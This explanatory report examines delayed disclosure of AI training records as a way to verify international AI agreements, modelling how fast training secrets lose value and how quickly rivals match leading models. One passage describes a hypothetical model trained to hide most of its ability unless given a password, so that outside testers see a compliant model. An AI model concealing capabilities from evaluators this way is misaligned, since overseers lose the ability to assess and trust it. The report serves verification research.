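# Delayed Disclosure of AI Training Details and Its Use in Verification

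## What are training details, and why would inspectors need them?

Delayed disclosure is a proposed way of checking whether AI developers have kept to an agreement. A developer would seal the records of how it made a model and release them to inspectors or the public only after an agreed time. The proposal addresses a problem facing any treaty that limits AI development. Suppose two rival states agree not to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, or on data about dangerous pathogens. An inspector checking whether a particular model was trained within those limits would learn most from the code, data and logs behind it. But the model's owner least wants anyone to see those records, because a competitor could use them to build a model just as good.

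### What the records contain

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that some writers instead use the phrase for any model above a fixed level of dangerous capability, regardless of what other models can do. The relative sense matters for secrecy because a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, and the secrets of how it was made may then be worth less.

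Developers make such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for months to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

Training details are something else: information on how the developer arrived at the weights. They fall into four kinds.

- Architecture is the design of the network. The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models.
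- Data covers what the model learned from and how the developer chose it, for example a new way of cleaning text at very large scale.
- Methods are the training procedures, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer.
- Efficiency is how much computation or money a given level of performance took. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, reported spending $5.6 million on computation for the final run of its V3 model, a figure that left out all the earlier experiments.

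The distinction between weights and know-how comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and excludes weights and raw datasets. Someone who steals weights can use that one model at once, while someone who steals an insight must still build a model but can apply the insight to every later one, given enough chips, data and engineers. If a rival had obtained the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it publicly, the rival would have gained no finished product, but it could have improved every model it trained from then on. Weights and insights overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. "Training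 details" is a broader term than "algorithmic insights" because it also includes plain facts, such as which datasets a developer used.

Insights are often small enough to convey in a few words. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an overheard phone call could give away an idea as important as the transformer. An inspector could therefore do damage without carrying anything out of the building.

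### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Many of the rules that states might want concern how a model was trained, which its behaviour does not reliably show. The amount of computation in a training run follows from the architecture and the quantity of data, so an inspector checking a cap on computation needs to know both. An inspector checking a ban on certain data needs to see the data. Examining only the model would be simpler, and may be enough for some rules.

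A fixed cap on computation restricts developers less over time as training becomes more efficient. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer who stays exactly at the limit for two years can reach a level of performance that would have taken eight times the computation at the start. Inspectors therefore need some information about efficiency to tell what the cap still prevents.

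Inspectors may need to see how a model was trained because a developer could cheat deliberately. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a developer that has found a secret way to improve its models and also trains its new model to hide most of its ability unless a user types a password. Outside testers see an ordinary, compliant model. The training code and data might reveal the deception, but the code is plausibly the most sensitive thing the developer owns.

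### The trade-off between transparency and security

Verification means any process by which parties to an agreement assess one another's compliance. Its intrusiveness is the amount of sensitive information it exposes to the inspecting side. Measures for verifying AI agreements would vary widely in intrusiveness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declaring which chips one owns and declaring what one did with them. A list of chips gives a rival little that it could directly use, but a declaration of how they were used would contain weights and algorithms, which are an AI company's core property.

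Inspections can reveal too much, which is an old problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections, so a full explanation must also cover why states refuse them.

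Their model has two states. B may arm in secret and A may watch. In each short period B decides whether to pay a cost *k* for a probability λ of gaining a new capability. If B does so, A receives a warning at the start of the next period with probability τ. A deal spares both sides an arms race or a war, and so creates a surplus *S*. A can pay B for compliance out of this surplus and can stop paying on discovering a violation. Write *G* for what B gains by arming successfully instead of suffering the punishment, and δ for the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. B then has no reason to cheat if

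δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation. The left-hand side is the reward B would forfeit, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the arming succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitoring catches it first. The demands on monitoring can grow quickly as B's secret effort becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 2, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. A must be able to detect the effort 39% of the time if it has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and 93% of the time if that chance is 20%.

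Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however great the temptation. But inspectors also see other things, so there is a security requirement, which sets a maximum level of openness. Past that point, A has learned so much that it would gain more by attacking or out-arming B than by keeping the deal. No agreement is possible when the minimum is above the maximum.

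Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this trade-off fairly well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful limits applied to large warships, which governments could count by espionage, without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only arms that each superpower could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman chose these three settings for variety, and together they account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This is good evidence that the trade-off is common, but weaker evidence that it decides most cases. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* examines another influence, arguing, according to its New Books Network page, that uncertainty from leadership changes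 or social unrest can make arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity closely resembles a permitted one, and when other secrets are kept at the same site. Both conditions seem to hold for AI training. A forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one and much of the same code, and the details that would prove compliance are themselves secret. Civilian companies own most of the sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to threaten a state less than inspections of military ones, but I would not rely heavily on this. If states come to see AI as a source of military power, a company's training method is a military secret too. Even trade secrets alone have helped to block verification. Harack and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol partly because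 effective checks would have exposed the civilian biotechnology industry's secrets.

### Three meanings of delay

Time plays little part in Coe and Vaynman's model. The warning arrives after one short period, and what inspectors learn does not become outdated. Delaying disclosure is an attempt to make use of the fact that real information becomes outdated. "Delay" can refer to three different arrangements, which protect different people.

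One form of delayed disclosure is late publication, in which the developer releases training details to everybody after a lag, much as a company might publish a technical paper a year after launching a product. The lag protects the developer from its competitors and the developer's government from rival governments, but that protection ends on publication. The details must therefore have become harmless by then, even in the hands of people who would misuse them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after the main training, which are cheap enough that a small team could use them to strengthen a model it had downloaded. The benefit of publication is that anyone in the world can check the developer's account.

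Under late inspection, only inspectors see the details, and they see them after the lag. The lag protects the inspected side from the inspecting side, and competitors and the public learn nothing unless an inspector talks. The details only need to have lost their value by then to the inspectors' own government and anyone it might tell. But the delay also creates a risk for the inspecting side, because a developer that hands over its records a year late has had a year to rewrite them.

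A retrospective audit closes that gap. The developer preserves its records at the time of the training run and gives inspectors a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The fingerprint doesn't protect the developer's secrets. Their safety depends on how long the audit is delayed and who does the checking. A program that reports only "pass" or "fail" reveals very little even if it runs the next day, whereas a human expert who reads the code may remember it for life. Waiting can also help inspectors, since better tests may exist by then. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to submit their algorithms to tests invented later, so that a developer who cheated could never be sure of escaping detection.

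### How current verification proposals protect secrets

The main studies of AI verification from 2024 and 2025 rely much more on technology than on delay to keep secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare their weights, training data and code only to systems that prevent anyone from reading them. One such system is confidential computing, a security feature of some chips. Both sides supply encrypted data, the hardware runs only a program that both have approved, and a digital signature confirms where the result came from. Another is a trusted cluster, a group of computers whose physical security both sides can confirm, so that it can take in a lot of information but release only a verdict.

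Scher and Thiergart also suggest using approved programs on secure chips, and a mutually trusted data centre where inspectors could re-run parts of a declared training run. Neither study's summary lists delay among its protections. One of Baker and colleagues' remedies would conflict with delay. They worry that even storing sensitive material, such as medical data or classified intelligence, creates a risk of leaks, so they suggest keeping it for only a short period, perhaps days. An auditor who arrived a year later would have the fingerprint but not the material needed to check it.

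Verification technology does not yet work well enough to reduce the need for delay. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of development. Their stopgap is to give inspectors access where the technology is missing. This is feasible sooner but more intrusive, and it brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The case for delay is strongest here, as a way to make access tolerable until better tools exist.

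Harack and colleagues propose time lags, although their main scheme also rests on confidential computing. Under what they call cryptographic escrow, a state commits to information now and reveals it later. The lag can shrink as trust grows, until disclosure is immediate. They warn that the sealed records may contain a lie that goes unnoticed for a long time unless someone opens a sample early, either at random or on challenge.

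Their other proposal, algorithmic escrow, is closer to late publication. Developers would register a fingerprint of their training code, and an agreement would force them to publish the code once it met certain conditions. One condition might be that the code was registered "more than a few years earlier", on the assumption that openly available models had caught up or that every serious competitor already knew the technique. Developers of the largest models might also have to reveal their algorithms sooner, in extreme cases before training ends. This makes sense if the largest models are the most dangerous, but it would require the quickest disclosure where the secrets are probably worth most. Harack and colleagues offer these as ideas to explore, and "a few years" is a guess not based on measurement.

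The inspecting side wants short delays, to limit the time a violator can operate undetected, and the inspected side will generally want long ones. In the invented example above, a violator with a 10% chance of success per period has a 47% chance of succeeding within six periods, so a lag of that length would often deliver the evidence too late. Whether any lag could satisfy both sides depends on how fast training secrets lose their value and how late detection can come and still deter violations.

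## How can the useful life of a training secret be measured?

A training secret can lose its value when better techniques replace it or competitors obtain it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both as parts of an insight's shelf life, which is how long it gives its holder something others lack. To estimate the shelf life of a new training technique, a developer would ask whether it will still be among the best in three years and how soon someone else will discover it independently. They write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay uniquely valuable for years.

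That range is too wide to set a delay by. A one-year lag would be too long for a secret that lasts for weeks and far too short for one that lasts for years. The RAND researchers did not try to narrow the range, because they aimed to describe how insights leak and how to guard them, and they left each organisation to judge what its own insights are worth. They also mention only independent discovery when they discuss shelf life. Leaks matter just as much for delayed disclosure, because an inspector cannot reveal to a rival a secret it has already heard from a former employee.

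Two simple models can estimate how long a training secret stays useful. One converts the computation the secret saves into a head start in months, and the other describes how fast the secret's value falls.

### The head-start model

Suppose an insight cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor *g*. A rival without it needs *g* times as much computation today. But the rival is becoming more efficient too, through its own work and through published research. If efficiency in the field improves by a factor *a* each year, then after *t* years the rival needs only *g*/*a*^*t* times what the holder needed at the start. The rival has reached the holder's starting point when that ratio falls to one, which takes

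*t* = ln *g* / ln *a* years.

A twofold saving is therefore worth about 7.6 months if efficiency triples every year, which is roughly the historical rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. It is worth about 4.6 months if efficiency grows sixfold every year, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The table also includes a slower case, a twofold yearly gain, which is the bottom of the two-to-sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

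| Computation saved by the insight | Head start at 2× a year | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3.2 months | 2.0 months | 1.2 months |
| Twofold | 12.0 months | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Tenfold | 39.9 months | 25.2 months | 15.4 months |

A secret's useful life grows only with the logarithm of the saving, so a tenfold saving lasts just 3.3 times as long as a twofold one. It also depends heavily on the yearly rate of progress, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates run from 1 to 50 times a year, depending on which family of models they use to work out the effect of extra computation. A twofold saving lasts two months at 50 times a year, but at a rate of 1, which means no progress, the rival never catches up.

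A record that inspectors open before the head start ends still has some value to a rival. At threefold yearly progress, a rival who learned of the twofold saving after three months could cut its computation by about a third, and one who learned of it after six months could cut it by about 13%.

These figures assume that the holder and the rival have the same amount of computation, that progress is steady, and that the insight saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. The last assumption is doubtful. Ho and colleagues also make it, because they lacked data to test it, but they point out that efficiency might improve faster in very large runs than in small ones. If the same is true of individual insights, a secret could be worth much more to a government with a giant data centre than to a small laboratory.

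The model also treats every insight as a saving in computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithmic advances can also enable new kinds of capabilities. If no realistic amount of extra computation can make up for a missing idea, *g* is effectively infinite and the formula gives no useful answer.

### The decay model

The other model treats the loss of a secret as a matter of chance. Let *s* be the yearly rate at which better techniques supersede it, and *h* the yearly rate at which rivals rediscover it or learn of it through leaks. If the secret was worth *V*₀ at the start, its average remaining value after a lag of *L* years is

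*V*(*L*) = *V*₀ × e^(−(*s* + *h*)*L*).

The half-life is ln 2 / (*s* + *h*). A half-life of six months corresponds to a combined rate of about 1.39 per year. A quarter of the value remains after one year and a sixteenth after two. The value falls to 10% after about 20 months and to 1% after about 40, so the length of a safe delay depends heavily on how much remaining value a developer will accept losing.

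The model's assumption of constant rates is convenient but probably wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer some ideas, such as reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product. For a visible idea, *h* jumps on the day the developer releases the AI model, so a delay counted from the training run could expire before rivals have had a chance to learn from the product.

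The right value of *h* also depends on which rival matters. Suppose five equally able rivals search independently, and the median time until one of them finds the secret is six months. The median time for any particular rival is then 30 months. A company that fears losing its market lead may need to use the shorter figure. If the inspectors come from one foreign government and would share what they learn only with it, the company's own government should care about the longer figure.

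### When an insight adds to later ones

Both models fail when later insights add to an earlier one instead of replacing it. A new training procedure may replace an old one entirely, but removing duplicated text from the training data can still help a developer that has changed almost everything else about how it trains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists that step among the easy gains that AI research has already used up.

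In the head-start model, a rival reaches the holder's starting point after 7.6 months. By then, the holder has advanced further and is still using the insight. If the rival learns the insight at that point, and it works alongside everything the rival has since discovered, the rival can halve its computation just as it could have on the first day. The formula correctly measures how far ahead the holder was, but it does not show when the secret becomes safe to reveal.

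In the decay model, nothing supersedes such an insight, so *s* is zero and only its exclusivity decays, at the rate *h*. Suppose the typical secret has a half-life of six months, with supersession and discovery contributing equally. An insight that nothing supersedes then has a half-life of a year and takes 40 months to fall to 10% of its value. If supersession accounts for three quarters of the typical decay, the insight has a half-life of two years and takes more than six and a half years to fall to 10%. A negotiator who based the delay on how fast training secrets lose value on average would release the most durable ones much too early.

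A real training record would contain both kinds. In a hypothetical record, 90% of the value lies in details with a half-life of four months and 10% in an insight with a half-life of four years. The record's total value falls to 10% in a little under 21 months, almost as if it had the six-month half-life used above. But it takes about four years to fall to 5%, because nearly all the value left by then is in the insight. Extending the delay from two years to three would reduce the insight's value only slightly.

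A secret that speeds up research can stay useful even longer. Tadepalli models a loop in which better software lets a fixed stock of chips do more AI research, which produces better software. Progress accelerates without more chips or people in 49% of the simulations. If two developers followed the same accelerating path six months apart, the leader's advantage in efficiency would keep growing even though its lead in months stayed the same. Neither of the simple models allows for this.

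### How quickly company secrets leak

Older research on industrial secrets mostly bears on *h*. The classic study is a 1985 survey by the American economist Edwin Mansfield. According to *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021), it covered a random sample of 100 research-intensive American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries. In more than half of the cases, competitors learned of a major research and development decision in less than 18 months. Information about how a new product worked leaked about a year after the firm had developed it.

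Training details are more like the workings of a product than the decision to develop one, so the one-year figure is the better guide. If that figure is treated as a half-life, *h* is about 0.7 per year. Half of such secrets would then leak within a year, but a tenth would still be secret after 40 months.

Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen asked firms in Flanders similar questions in 2014. They thought digital communication might have made leaks faster, but found no sign that it had. Firms reported an average of 14.9 months before important information reached competitors, and 19.0 months between a product's launch and its imitation. The averages come from only 82 and 97 answers, respectively, out of a sample of 423 small and medium-sized firms. In trial interviews, firms had found the question about timing difficult even when asked only for a rough estimate.

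The 14.9-month average also makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because only firms that had noticed a leak could say how long it took. About 35% of the sample reported no leak at all. Of the firms that gave a time, 70% put it at 18 months or less. If those firms were typical of all the firms that had a leak, only about 45% of the whole sample lost a secret within 18 months. But some of the firms that reported no leak may have failed to notice one.

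A rival that knows a secret still has to put it to use. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes an earlier study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, imitators needed about 70% of the original development time and about 65% of the cost. The times varied widely. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than 100%. Imitation cost at least as much as the original development for about one product in seven, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Patents did not reveal this know-how, and rivals could not easily get it, at least for a while.

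Within four years of launch, competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the study. If the rate was constant, exclusive use had a half-life of about three years, compared with about one year for exclusive knowledge in the 1985 survey. The two studies covered different products, and patents slowed some imitators, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how long it takes to act on a secret. Still, it suggests that a leak is an early sign of lost value and that much of the loss comes later.

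This lag between learning a secret and using it helps the case for disclosure, since a rival who reads a year-old record cannot profit from it immediately. But the lag may protect AI developers less than it protected Mansfield's manufacturers. His imitation costs included pilot plants, equipment and starting up production, whereas a developer that already has the chips and engineers could try a new technique in its next training run. An inspector who reads working code may also pick up the kind of know-how that otherwise spreads slowly.

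Studies of citations suggest even slower diffusion, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how long a secret stays secret. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses references to scientific papers to trace how ideas spread through the American economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Because a published paper is available to everyone from the day it appears, these lags mainly reflect how long people take to absorb and build on an idea.

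### How long government secrets last

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. The task force, which included Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, thought it more reasonable to assume that others would learn the information in as little as one year, through independent discovery, espionage or other means.

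The two numbers refer to different things, as a fuller answer later in the document shows. Five years was the average life that "one may guess" for tightly controlled information, while one year was the longest that the department should rely on secrecy for vital information. Both were judgements by experienced people, who gave examples but no dataset. They noted that the Soviet Union had quickly learned about America's wartime nuclear work, and that neither Britain nor China took long to develop hydrogen weapons despite elaborate American and Soviet precautions.

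The one-year figure is a poor benchmark for delayed disclosure because it errs on the low side. The task force was warning officials against depending on secrecy, so a low number was the cautious choice. A developer deciding when it is safe to open its records needs to estimate how long a secret might still be valuable if rivals are slow. In the decay model, an average life of five years means that only 18% of secrets get out within the first year, so most would still be worth stealing when a one-year delay ended.

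*h* also seems to depend on how valuable the secret is. An average of five years for closely held information is compatible with a year or less for vital information if adversaries look hardest for what matters most. Companies seem to behave the same way. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen cite a 1961 study in which Mansfield found that imitation tends to come faster when an invention is more profitable. The most important training secrets could therefore lose their exclusivity sooner than minor ones, even if nothing supersedes them.

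The Defense Science Board task force recommended that every classified document carry a date for automatic declassification, generally between one and five years away, with extensions only on clear evidence that circumstances had changed. Much of the technical information then marked Top Secret took twelve years to become fully public. The task force said that any lead gained through secrecy would be "transitory unless each advance is followed by another". It wanted most research open from the start and thought secrecy most useful for detailed designs and special manufacturing techniques, which agrees with Mansfield's finding about know-how. For AI, this suggests that the general idea behind a new method may soon be worth little as a secret, while the working code and settings stay valuable for longer.

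The law scholar Peter Swire argued in 2015 that government secrets had become harder to keep. American classification rules normally require agencies to declassify documents after 25 years, but in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a preview of the full paper published by Just Security, he writes that important secrets may come out within "months or a few years". He gives three causes. Computing and the internet make it easy to copy and publish files; many information technology workers distrust official secrecy; and intelligence agencies now break into systems that ordinary people also use, where targets can detect the intrusions.

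Swire does not measure a half-life, and the 25-year rule shows how long officials may keep a secret, which is weak evidence of how long secrets used to last. His main evidence is a list of well-known breaches, such as the 2015 theft of records on 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. Such a list can't include secrets that nobody has exposed. His argument about the workforce may well apply to AI developers, which hire from the same pool of people, but it is only about leaks and is no reason to think that training details become obsolete any faster.

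None of these studies estimated *s*, the rate at which new techniques supersede old ones, which may be the larger of the two rates in AI. The time rivals take to match a leading model is an indirect measure of *s*, but it also reflects rediscovery and leaks.

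## How quickly do rivals match the leading developers?

It is easier to measure how long rivals take to match a leading AI model than how long the secrets behind it last. Researchers most often measure the open-weight gap, which is how long the best downloadable models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly fall between two and seven months. These estimates compare finished models, so they show when a rival reached a level of performance, but not how.

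### The open-weight gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from May 2024 to December 2026 using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind in 2026.

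The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows daily until a better open model appears. The 64-day figure is more useful here because it measures how long that level of performance stayed exclusive.

Catch-up time can be measured only for levels that an open model has already reached. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points against Kimi's 337, and nobody knows how long open developers will need to close that gap. If that proves harder than closing the last gap, an average of completed catch-ups will underestimate the time needed. The Flemish survey of company leaks had the same flaw, because firms could date only leaks that had already happened.

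Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index and put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Over 4.4 months, the length of task that closed models can complete grows 1.74-fold.

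The gap in cybersecurity seems somewhat larger. Barry compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Barry also measured the lag from October, although a US government testing centre had already published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Measured from the model's release, the lag was about a month shorter, or perhaps a little more.

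The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because its tests included fewer simulations than short tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning as well as poor hacking skills.

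| Measured by | What the test covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon's Ergo, the best American model | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
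| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months in October 2026 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on its tests is narrowing. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps of April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared. By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had nearly done so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model with that ability. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's scores support the same conclusion.

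Rivals that sell closed models can be even closer. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, a spread of roughly four months. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index about six weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. But according to Mantell and Stewart, Google had not been that close to the frontier since February, so even one of the world's richest developers can lag further behind for more than half a year.

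### How DeepSeek matched o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The company publicly described this idea but did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and published its weights and an account of how it was trained. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind o1, measured from release to release.

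*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* traces the project behind o1 back to at least November 2023, when OpenAI called it Q*. DeepSeek published a working equivalent about 14 months after that date, but only four months after o1's release. Buck and Anders, who write for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the technique.

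That difference matters for setting a delay. Suppose an agreement had required OpenAI to open its records to foreign inspectors six months after the first successful experiments. If those took place in November 2023, the inspectors would have read the method in May 2024, four months before OpenAI released o1 and eight months before DeepSeek released R1. A six-month delay counted from o1's release would have ended in March 2025, after DeepSeek had published its account.

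The case fits the earlier point that a visible idea doesn't stay secret for long once customers can use the product. But it's a single case, and DeepSeek may have been working on similar methods before September 2024. If so, the release of o1 sped up DeepSeek's work less than the dates suggest.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Rivals also catch up because everyone learns to do more with the same computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others, analysed hundreds of older models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, expresses this as 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. The newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, sixfold a year, comes from test scores across many benchmarks. By the head-start formula, a tenfold saving in computation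 gives a lead of 30 months at the older rate and 15 months at the newer one.

An average rate does not show where the gains come from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual improvements. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Undoing all of them together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, raised the computation needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

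Gundlach and colleagues found much larger savings when they increased the scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, and they put it at about 77-fold for the computation developers used in 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights.

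If the result holds, the most valuable insights of that decade were public for most of the time they were useful. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. DeepMind published the better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, in 2022, and Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew of it before then. If they are right, the rule was hardly a secret even before publication, because three companies already had it.

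A small developer's secrets, though, may keep it ahead for longer than the average rate implies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at small scales improved less than 100-fold over the whole period, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold saving gives a head start of 20 months, compared with about nine at the 2.5-fold average.

An agreement to limit computation could change these rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs but offers another possible reason: researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because their budgets kept growing. Under a cap, they might look for savings that work within it. Such insights would then become more common. They would also become more sensitive, because a developer would need them to get around the limit.

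### How much of a model's performance is specific to its developer?

A model can be better than its rivals because its developer used more computation, because the whole field has become more efficient, or because the developer has an advantage of its own. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They calculated training computation from the size of the model and the amount of text it had learned from, and then fitted the equation

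ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)] = β₀ + β log₁₀ *c* + *period* + *company* + *residual*.

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and *c* is its training computation. The period term captures progress that all developers shared. The company term captures how much better a developer's models consistently are than expected from their training computation and release date. The residual is the variation in each model's score that these factors don't explain.

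Dividing any of these terms by β gives the equivalent saving in computation, as a power of ten. β is 0.789, so ten times more computation would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period term for models from late 2024 and early 2025 is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so a developer in the first period, which ran to September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much computation to reach the same score. But the term for the period in between is almost the same, at 0.702. All the measured shared progress therefore came between the first period and the second, which doesn't fit the steady improvement assumed in the head-start formula.

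Company effects account for 14–18% of the differences in performance, and as much as 34% in some narrower samples of models from major developers. Computation accounts for 32% in the full sample. Computation, time period and company together leave almost half of the variation unexplained. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of computational efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. Developers evidently can't repeat their best results at will, so a record of one successful run may be more useful than a general description of the company's methods.

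More computation was the main reason the best models improved. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computation, enough to explain the whole improvement. Computation accounts for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. On this evidence, a rival that read OpenAI's records but lacked the necessary chips could not have built GPT-4.5.

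Below the frontier, know-how mattered much more. Among the major developers, the computation needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold, and company effects and shared progress contributed about equally. The smallest model to reach that score was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original. The figure for its computation seems to cover only that final stage, so part of the 50-fold drop may come from leaving out the computation Nvidia had already used to train the larger model.

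The study's estimates are least precise for the companies whose secrets matter most. It estimated that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, OpenAI 10 times and Microsoft 60 times. Taken at face value, OpenAI was 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. That is a head start of 10 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 20 months if it improves 2.5-fold. But OpenAI's company effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so its true advantage over small developers could be zero or very large. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. OpenAI and its closest competitors publish little about their training, so Mertens and colleagues had to rely on a website's guesses for several large closed models. When they left those models out, scale still explained most of the progress at the frontier, but the frontier then consisted of weaker models.

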